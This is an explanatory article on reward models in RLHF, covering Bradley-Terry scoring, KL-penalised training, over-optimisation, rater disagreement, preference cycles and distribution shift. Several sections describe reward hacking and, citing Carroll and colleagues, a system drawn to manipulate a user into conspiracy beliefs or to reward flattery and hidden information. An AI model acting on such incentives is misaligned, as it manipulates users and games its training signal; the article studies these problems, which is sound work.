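# Fixed and learned reward models: what it assumes to give each prompt and response a constant score in alignment training

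## What is a reward model, and how is it used in training?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers fit it to records of human choices between responses, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. The reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains against it, so a given response to a given prompt gets the same score throughout training.

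### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt is the text that a user or developer enters into a language model, and a response is the text that the model produces. The model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could give to a prompt.

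In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt, the action is a complete response, and the policy is the language model being trained. Training makes some responses more likely and others less likely.

### The three stages

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the clearest description of the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models.

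The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained language model predicts how text on the internet continues, which is a different task from following an instruction. About 40 contractors therefore wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, which is the starting point for reinforcement learning and the baseline that developers compare the trained policy with afterwards.

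In the second stage the researchers fitted the reward model. They sampled four to nine responses to each prompt, mostly from the supervised policies, and asked the contractors to rank them. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response, so ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons. The data covered about 33,000 prompts. The reward model began as a copy of a supervised language model. The researchers replaced its last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number.

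The third stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy. They used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. The reward model scores responses in place of the contractors, so the policy can generate and get scores for far more responses than any group of people could read.

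### From choices to scores

People in the second stage do not supply scores. They only pick one response over another, and something has to connect those choices to numbers. Nearly all preference reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y1 and y0 for two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of a response. Then

P(y1 preferred to y0) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y0))

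where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores have a gap of 0 and a predicted preference of 50%. If y1 scores 1 point higher, the prediction is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so each additional point multiplies the odds in favour of y1 by about 2.7.

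Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that these predictions match the recorded choices. If y1 now stands for the response that the person chose, the loss on one comparison is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y0))

and training lowers the average of this quantity over the whole dataset. Suppose the current scores put y1 ahead by 1 point. If the person did choose y1, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose the other response, it is 1.31, and the update pulls the two scores together much harder. Where labellers disagree about the same pair, the loss is lowest at the gap that reproduces their split: 73 choices against 27 correspond to a gap of almost exactly 1. The size of a gap thus carries information about how often people would agree, beyond the bare order of the responses.

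The height of the scores carries no such information. Take any prompt and add the same constant c to the score of every response to it. The gap becomes

(r(x, y1) + c) − (r(x, y0) + c) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y0)

and neither the predicted preference nor the loss changes. Scores of 3 and 2 predict a 73% preference, as do scores of 103 and 102. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because every comparison in the data is between two responses to the same prompt. It follows that a score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another do not, by themselves, show that the first response is better. (Multiplying the scores is another matter: doubling a gap of 1 raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%.)

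The data don't determine the zero point, so researchers set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead sets the initial policy's average score to 0, which makes different reward models easier to compare.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar labellers 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers whose data they had seen. The labellers themselves agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so on responses like those in its training data, a reward model can come close to the limit that human disagreement sets.

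### Training the policy against the scores

The simplest goal for the third stage would be the highest possible average score. In practice developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

objective = average score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, one samples responses from the trained policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is in nats if the logarithms are natural, and it is 0 when the two policies are identical.

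Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with scores of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. A policy that gives the better one 90% raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.9. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.04, far less than the 0.4 gain in score. At β = 1, the penalty is 0.37, only slightly less than the gain. At β = 2, it is 0.74, so the policy would do better to stay at 50% than to move to 90%.

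Real policies move much further than that. Best-of-n sampling is a useful yardstick. It draws n responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 responses corresponds to roughly 6 nats and the best of 60,000 to roughly 10.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's responses from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on.

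The algorithms that carry out this training usually use the advantage, which is a response's reward minus a baseline, rather than the raw score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines the baseline as the reward that the current policy can expect on that prompt. PPO estimates it with an additional model, the value function. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), estimates it as the mean reward of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt. If four responses score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1 and the advantages are 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The update makes the first response more probable and the last two less probable, and does not push the second in either direction. Adding 100 to all four scores would also raise the mean by 100, so the advantages would not change. The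 arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores therefore has no effect on the policy either.

### How the sequence became standard

According to Ouyang and colleagues, researchers first developed learning from human preferences for simple simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to text. Some of the early work on language collected human labels continuously during training. Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches instead, mainly to improve their quality. They sent comparisons to labellers, fitted a reward model on everything collected so far, and optimised a policy against it. The policy's task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the dataset grew to 64,832 comparisons. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only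 to imitate the references.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the same sequence from summaries to general instructions. Labellers preferred the responses of their 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. After two results this large, fitting a reward model and then optimising against it became the default, and most later research on reward models used one of these two set-ups.

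Verifiable rewards, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, are now the standard in reinforcement learning for language models, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). Preference reward models are still used for open-ended tasks that no program can check. Baldo and colleagues' examples are creative writing and clinical counselling. For the counselling task, they fitted the reward model to the judgements of clinical psychologists.

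### Over-optimisation and the gold reward model

Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that once a measure becomes a target, it is no longer a good measure.

Studying reward model overoptimization requires measuring true quality at many points during training and for many reward models. Using human judges for this quickly becomes too expensive. Gao and colleagues point out that estimating preference probabilities accurately takes many labels, that the differences of interest are often small, and that fitting a curve requires many separate measurements.

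The researchers replaced human labellers with a second reward model, a 6-billion-parameter "gold" model whose scores defined what counted as good. They sampled pairs of responses from a policy, scored both with the gold model and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held back for testing. They then fitted smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels, and trained the policy against a proxy only. Because the gold model could score any response with little compute, the researchers could track both the proxy's score and the "true" score throughout the run.

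Ackermann and colleagues defend using a large model in place of human judgement by arguing that a small model imitating a large one resembles a large model imitating human judgement, which is more complex still. Researchers still use this set-up, with bigger models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

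Gao and colleagues' gold model is an imperfect substitute for human labellers. It never contradicts itself, whereas human labellers disagree in more than a quarter of cases, which is partly why the 2026 experiments add noise to the preferences. The gold and proxy models in the original study also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so their mistakes may resemble each other more than a model's mistakes resemble a person's. Lambert cautions in *Lecture 9* that the gold model is itself a proxy and that real models diverge from human judgement in a slightly different way. Gold-model experiments are therefore better evidence about the general shape of over-optimisation than about the exact point at which a reward model fitted to human choices will fail.

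## What does it mean to treat the scores as fixed?

The standard reward model is learned before policy training and then fixed during it. Policy training depends on whether the score r(x, y) stays the same while the policy changes.

There are four possible arrangements. Some scorers are not learned, such as a program that compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, applying the same rule throughout training. In standard RLHF, developers fit the reward model once and freeze it. Others refit it between rounds, as Stiennon and colleagues did with each new batch of labels, so a score is constant within a round but can change between rounds. The fourth option is to update the reward model throughout training, alternating with updates to the policy. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*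 that developers can run feedback collection, reward modelling and policy training at the same time, but often do them in sequence with language models.

### The assumptions behind a constant score

A constant r(x, y) combines six assumptions, and each can fail without the others.

| Assumption | What violates it |
|---|---|
| The reward model's parameters do not change | Retraining, between rounds or during training |
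| The same prompt and response always get the same score | A language model judge that samples its verdicts; a person who would answer differently tomorrow |
| Nothing outside the text matters, including which policy wrote it | Circumstances that affect the rater but never reach the scorer; reward models that also read the policy's internal states |
| One number serves all raters | Groups of people who want different things |
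| Preferences do not change | Time, new information, or the influence of the system itself |
| A response's value does not depend on its rivals | Near-duplicate responses; preferences that run in a circle |

Developers can make the first assumption true by freezing the reward model's parameters. An ordinary reward model then also satisfies the second, because it computes the same score from the same text every time. But the people whose judgement the model stands in for may still disagree or change their minds.

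### What constancy makes possible

Constant scores make the mathematics of training much simpler. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x. The average score on that prompt is

J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all responses. To raise J, the training algorithm needs its gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises J fastest. If r is constant, only π depends on those parameters. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

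grad J = E[ r(x, y) grad log π(y|x) ]

where E is the average over responses sampled from the policy. The algorithm can estimate this by sampling some responses, scoring them and using each score as a weight. The score enters as a plain number, so nobody has to differentiate the scorer. A neural network, a test suite and a human rating all work equally well.

If r itself depends on the policy's parameters, the product rule adds a second term:

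grad J = E[ r grad log π ] + E[ grad r ]

Suppose a policy answers every request for a joke with either joke A, with probability p, or joke B. Joke B always scores 0. Joke A scores 1 − p, because readers tire of it as they hear it more often. At p = 0.7, joke A scores 0.3, so an update that treats this score as constant makes A more probable. But the average score is p(1 − p), and its slope at p = 0.7 is −0.4, so A should become less probable. That slope is the sum of A's current score, 0.3, and the effect of A's score falling as p rises, −0.7. Updates that leave out this effect keep pushing p towards 1, where the average score is 0. The highest possible average is 0.25, at p = 0.5.

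Constancy also gives an exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, use the standard penalised objective, up to a scaling factor. If r is constant, the policy that maximises it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes

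β log Z(x) − β KL(π from π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The second part is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. In the earlier example, where two responses scored 1 and 0 and each started at 50%, the formula gives the better response a probability of 62% at β = 2, 73% at β = 1 and over 99.99% at β = 0.1.

The proof fails if r depends on π, because Z then changes with the policy too. For the two jokes, with β = 1 and a reference policy that tells each half the time, the formula has p on both sides and holds at p ≈ 0.60. But the best policy is p = 0.5, where the average score is highest and the penalty is zero.

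Methods that change the reward model usually avoid this complication by holding the scores constant within each policy update. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the policy generates several responses per prompt at the start of each training step. The reward model scores them, the policy updates against those recorded scores, and then the reward model updates, so the term E[grad r] never appears. Such a method takes a series of constant-score steps, with the scores changing between steps, and in the joke example with the penalty it would settle at 60%.

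It is sometimes better to leave the term out, because it credits the policy for changing how the scorer judges. That credit is useful when the scores depend on the policy because readers really do get bored, but if the policy can sway the scorer, the term gives it an incentive to do so.

### Constant scores and changing advantages

A response's training signal can change even when its score is constant. Huang and colleagues calculate a response's advantage by subtracting the mean score of the other responses in its group from its own score. If a response scores 3 and the others score 1, 2 and 6, its advantage is 3 − 3 = 0, and the update does not push its probability up or down. If the others score 4, 5 and 6, its advantage is 3 − 5 = −2, and the update makes it less probable. (GRPO includes the response itself in the mean, which gives 0 and −1.5.) As the policy improves, the same response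 can go from a positive advantage to a negative one.

Subtracting a baseline from the scores does not change what the policy is optimising. If the baseline b doesn't depend on the response, subtracting it removes E[b grad log π] from the expected gradient. This term equals b times the gradient of the sum of all the response probabilities, and it is zero because that sum is always 1. The baseline makes estimates from a limited sample less noisy, but averaged over many samples, the direction of the update is the same. Because the baseline can change during training, a change in a response's advantage is not evidence that its score has changed.

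### One score for people who disagree

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, trace the single score to the assumption that a hidden function gives every prompt and response one true score, which human feedback reveals. They argue that a distribution of scores would be more accurate, because different people score the same response differently and one person's judgement varies with factors that nobody records. The score also depends on the task. A good summary of a passage is a bad expansion of it, so the text's score means little unless the prompt states which the user wanted.

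A single score also doesn't show how raters disagree. A gap of 1 between two responses predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Each rater might choose it 73% of the time, or 73% of raters might always choose it and the other 27% never. The fitted gap is the same in both cases, but in the second, a policy that always gives the higher-scoring response will always give 27% of people the response they like less.

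Casper and colleagues report that agreement among labellers, and between labellers and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77% in three major RLHF projects. Standard training treats the disagreement as noise, so the scores follow the majority's preference.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out how a reward model combines conflicting judgements. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received. They prove that if every pair of responses is equally likely to come up for comparison, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses.

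Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that one user in five has a low income, and that the information is worth 10 units to them and −1 to everyone else. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favour the response without the information, so the response with it gets a fitted score about 1.4 lower. Comparisons record which response a person prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone. The fitted order is correct, however, if people's judgements vary around the average in the same way for every response. Serious errors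 are most likely where a minority cares far more than the majority about particular responses.

They then tested the idea on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's input does not include which standard applied. They gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, and counted how often the harmful response scored higher than the safe one. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both did so 25% of the time.

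As an alternative, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response, which is wide where raters or rating standards conflict. They then ranked responses by the bottom 1% of the distribution, so that a response that rates badly under one standard gets a low score even if it rates well under the other. In the better of two versions, the harmful response won 13% of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward model. Both versions did worse than the ordinary model when responses were ranked by average score, so the cautious ranking was essential. These tests show only which responses the reward models score higher, because Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy against them.

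### Preferences that change

A single rater's preferences may also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one for each state of mind a person might be in. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another. In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first Bob rates this at −100, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each moment, its best policy is to convert him, because it loses 100 on the first step, makes it back on the second and is ahead from the third.

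Fitting a reward model once and then freezing it removes that incentive, because the model keeps applying Bob's original preferences. Carroll and colleagues show that this can cause a different problem, which they call reward lock-in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, the best policy under the frozen model is to keep him one and to draw him back if he loses interest. Retraining the reward model would not necessarily help, since Bob would express the same preference again. Freezing also does not rule out influence altogether. Another character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet. A system that maximises his initial preferences pushes him to become one, even though he will hate being one.

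Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such situations. All of them either reward influence that people may not want or are so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

These small invented examples, with chosen numbers, show that the incentives can exist, but not how strong they are in practice, and they mostly concern long interactions. In standard RLHF, the policy writes one response and no person reads it during optimisation, so the policy cannot change anyone's mind at that stage. Influence can still enter through the labels, because raters choose after reading the responses. Carroll and colleagues point out that training can therefore favour flattery, an air of authority or hiding information. If these won comparisons during data collection, a frozen reward model will keep rewarding them.

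### Responses that compete with each other

The last assumption is that a response's value does not depend on which other responses it is compared with. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. When the choice is between "dog" and "cat", each gets 50%, so a reward model gives them equal scores, and "feline" should get the same score as "cat". The extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options makes each option's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so it predicts a third for each of the three words. But adding a synonym for "cat" does not change how many people prefer dogs, so the true figures are 50% for "dog" and 25% each for "cat" and "feline".

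Economists call the faulty assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. Xu and colleagues show that this assumption can reverse a reward model's ranking. They used short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. When each comparison had one answer of each kind and a large majority preferred GPT-4's, the reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher. When each comparison had one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher, although the majority's taste had not changed. The three GPT-4 answers had split the majority's vote. For example, if 70% of people prefer the informative style, each of the three gets about 23% of the choices, and the one short answer gets 30%.

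Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced when, as is usual, raters compare two responses at a time. Ouyang and colleagues also avoid it, even though they collected longer rankings, because they broke each ranking into pairs. The result is mainly a warning for developers who ask people to pick a favourite from a list.

### Preference cycles

A more basic problem with pairwise comparisons is that a group's preferences can form a cycle even if no individual's do. Suppose that three people rank responses A, B and C. The first ranks them C, A, B, the second B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use an example with this structure to show the problem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

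No set of scores can reproduce this. A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, put it in terms of gaps. A two-thirds preference corresponds to a gap of log 2, or 0.69, so the three gaps around the circle should add up to 2.08. But

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

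for any scores whatsoever. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives the responses equal scores and predicts 50% everywhere. This is a case of misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true preferences. More data would not help.

The Bradley-Terry model can be misspecified even when preferences don't form a cycle. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B and two-thirds prefer B to C, each score gap is log 2, so the gap between A and C is 2 log 2 and the model predicts that 80% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 70%, scores can still rank the three responses correctly, but they can't match all three percentages.

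In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. They also prove that if at least three labellers each draw a ranking at random, from a distribution that gives every ranking some chance, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But a huge number of possible responses contains vastly more possible trios, so one cycle somewhere among them is little evidence of cycles among the responses that a policy is likely to produce. People also agree about many things, which rules out some cycles. For example, if everyone prefers any correct answer to any wrong one, no cycle can include both correct and wrong answers.

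Dong and colleagues add that the reward model's design affects which cycles matter. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the score from them. If A and C have the same features, they must get the same score. The features then no longer show the cycle, but the model predicts an even split between A and C where the real split is two to one. Richer features reduce this second kind of error but can expose more cycles. In experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Those experiments used fairly simple text encoders, so they do not show how much error cycles cause in a large reward model.

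### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues propose training a preference model instead of giving each response a single score. The model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a person prefers the first. Because it doesn't place responses on one scale, it can represent cyclic preferences.

A policy then needs a different goal, because in a cycle every response loses to another. Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that people prefer. They look for a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game. For the cycle above, that policy gives A, B and C with a probability of one-third each. A reward model would treat the same situation very differently if one group of raters were slightly larger than the others. One response would then score slightly higher, and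 a policy that simply maximised the score would produce it every time. A small change in the mix of raters could make it switch entirely to another response. (A KL penalty softens this a good deal, since by the closed-form formula tiny gaps in score barely move the policy.)

In Nash learning, a response's reward is its probability of beating the opponent's response, so it changes whenever the opponent does. But the algorithm relies on the reward staying constant for one step at a time, so it holds the opponent fixed during that step. It then applies an exponential formula like the one for π*, with the probability of winning in place of the score, and updates the opponent.

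An experiment on summarising Reddit posts suggests that the moving opponent matters. In one version, Munos and colleagues kept the starting policy as the opponent throughout, which gives each summary a constant expected reward. In another, the opponent was a blend of the current policy and a little of the starting policy. A large language model judge preferred summaries from the moving-opponent version 84% of the time. That version also beat a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, by 60% to 40%. Munos and colleagues caution against reading much into the second comparison, because the two methods relied on different learned models and they had not tuned each method's settings.

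### Why the training responses affect the scores

Munos and colleagues also show that fitted scores depend partly on the training data. They prove that, with unlimited data, the scores correctly predict how often each response beats a random response from the training distribution, though they may be wrong about particular pairs. Unless the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences exactly, training on a different mix of the same responses leads to different scores.

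In the cycle, the effect can be large enough to reverse a preference. When A, B and C are equally common in the training data, they get equal scores. Now suppose that 80% of the training responses are C, and that A and B make up 10% each. A and B are then compared mostly with C, and most people prefer C to A and B to C. The best-fitting scores are about −0.48 for A, 0 for C and 0.48 for B. These scores predict that 72% of people prefer B to A, although two-thirds actually prefer A. Only 2% of the sampled pairs compare A with B, so an error on that pair barely worsens the fit.

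The mix of responses a policy produces changes as it trains, so a frozen reward model can go out of date even if it was the best possible fit to its original data. This problem is separate from the mistakes that a real reward model makes on unfamiliar responses. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers who train in several rounds have to learn a new reward model each round, but can keep a preference model and add new data to it. They caution that, with limited data, a preference model is also less reliable for the kinds of response it has rarely seen.

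## Why do fixed scores become less accurate as the policy changes?

A frozen reward model's error on a given response stays the same during training, but the policy's responses change. The reward model's accuracy is an average over those responses, so it can fall as the policy produces more responses that the reward model scores badly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training responses and on those of the optimised policy.

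### An example with answer length

Suppose that the quality of an answer depends only on its length L in words:

quality = −((L − 200)/50)²

The best answer has 200 words. The reward model gives an answer of length L the score w × L, where w is the model's only adjustable number. It can learn only that longer answers are better (a positive w) or that shorter answers are better (a negative w).

The starting policy writes answers of either 100 words, with a true quality of −4, or 150 words, with a true quality of −1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 3 means that people choose the longer answer 95% of the time. The reward model reproduces this rate exactly with w = 0.06, because 50 more words then add 3 points. More comparisons from the same policy would not change w. The scores in the table include a constant that makes them match true quality at 100 words.

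| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | −4 |
| 150 | −1 | −1 |
| 200 | 0 | 2 |
| 250 | −1 | 5 |
| 300 | −4 | 8 |
| 350 | −9 | 11 |

Training against these scores makes the answers longer. The added length improves them up to 200 words and makes them worse after that, but the score keeps rising. Given a 300-word answer and a 350-word answer, people would choose the shorter one 99% of the time, but the reward model predicts that they will choose the longer one 95% of the time.

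The error reverses the training signal. If the policy writes 300-word and 350-word answers equally often, the mean score is 9.5 and the longer answer has an advantage of +1.5. Measured by true quality, the mean is −6.5 and the longer answer has an advantage of −2.5. The update therefore raises the longer answer's probability when it should lower it.

### Why more data from the starting policy may not help

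Ackermann and colleagues make the same argument for reward models in general. θ denotes the reward model's parameters, and Loss(θ; π) is its average loss on comparisons between responses from a policy π. Developers fit the reward model to responses from the starting policy, π1. With unlimited data, they would find the parameters θ° that minimise Loss(θ; π1).

After some updates the policy is πi. The training algorithm now samples responses from πi and uses the reward model to calculate their advantages. The parameters that best predict preferences among these responses are θ*, which minimise Loss(θ; πi). Since nothing can have a lower loss than the minimum,

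Loss(θ°; πi) ≥ Loss(θ*; πi)

The two sides are equal when πi is the same as π1, which Ackermann and colleagues say is typically true only at the first training step. In the length example, θ° is w = 0.06. For answers of 300 and 350 words, θ* is w = −0.1. The loss on that pair is 3.03 with θ° and 0.04 with θ*.

The policy gradient depends on the reward model's scores, so errors in the scores cause errors in the gradient. An estimate is consistent if it converges on the right value as the data grow. Here the fitted parameters converge on θ°, but the correct parameters for the current policy are θ*, so the parameter and gradient estimates are generally inconsistent. A policy that maximises the scores from θ° can therefore do worse under θ* than one trained on θ*, even with unlimited comparisons and training.

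Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has only one situation, where each action is a point on a square. The true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units, too few to reproduce that surface. The reward model ranks pairs of actions accurately at first, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy changes, and the true reward rises and then falls.

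The derivation does not show how large the error will be. It also compares θ° with the best parameters available to the same reward model, and those parameters may still be poor. Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old comparisons to favour responses the current policy is likely to write, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee an optimal policy.

### When distribution shift would do no harm

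With unlimited data, fixed scores would stay accurate as the policy changes if the reward model were correctly specified and the starting policy had full coverage. A correctly specified reward model can reproduce the true preferences on every pair of responses. A starting policy with full coverage gives some probability to every response a later policy might write. The gap between the fitted scores of any two responses to a prompt would then be the true one, so the same parameters would be best for every policy and the gradient would be right throughout training.

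Correct specification alone is not enough. Suppose the reward model in the length example can also learn a curve, with the score aL + bL². The true quality has this form, apart from a constant, with a = 0.16 and b = −0.0004. But comparisons of 100 and 150 words only determine one gap:

50a + 12,500b = 3

Both the true values and the old straight line, with a = 0.06 and b = 0, satisfy this equation. Casper and colleagues warn that many reward models can fit the same feedback, even with infinite data. If the starting policy also sometimes wrote 200 words, comparisons with 150 words would add a second equation, 50a + 17,500b = 1. Only the true curve satisfies both equations, so the reward model would rank 300 words above 350 without having seen either length.

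That works because the curve has only two unknowns. A neural network can fit far more shapes, so it needs examples from many more places. A finite dataset can miss some of them, although unlimited sampling would eventually produce them because a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero. If the starting policy writes a certain kind of response once in a million times, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses and will probably include none of that kind.

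### Selecting for noise

Some scoring errors cause trouble even on familiar responses. Suppose each score equals the response's true quality plus an error that varies from one response to another and is unrelated to quality. The highest-scoring responses will tend to have both high quality and errors in their favour. Best-of-n sampling therefore selects for such errors, even though all its candidates come from the starting policy.

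Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart and argue that no inexact measure can avoid it. Gao and colleagues give a formula for its size:

expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so only half of any gain in score is real. A response that scores 3 points above the mean is, on average, 1.5 points better than the mean. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, the fraction is 80% and the real gain is 2.4 points.

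*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes this as apparently the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount the scores. The discount makes predictions of quality more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily improve the policy. Halving every gap in score, for example, leaves the responses in the same order. The order changes only if the discount is larger for some responses than for others.

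According to the formula, expected quality always rises with the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's scores rose and then fell, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. But the formula assumes that quality is normally distributed and that the noise is independent of quality and either normal or confined to a narrow range. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

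Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact except for a glitch that adds 10 points to one response in a thousand, regardless of quality. A response that scores 2 almost certainly has a quality of 2, but one that scores 10 is almost certainly an average response with the glitch, so its expected quality is about 0. Rare, large errors can therefore make expected quality fall as the score rises, even on responses like those in the training data.

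### Extrapolating to unfamiliar responses

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term extremal Goodhart for cases where optimisation moves into a region in which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. They say this can happen because the fitted relationship was too simple, as in the length example, where a straight line was good enough for the observed range, or because the relationship itself changes. Their example of the second is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

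Gao and colleagues expect that extrapolation was the main reason gold scores fell in their experiments. They reached this view partly by ruling out ordinary noise, and did not measure the two effects separately. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers are always better may score longer answers higher everywhere. *Embedded Agency* notes that extrapolation failures are harder to anticipate than selection for noise, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

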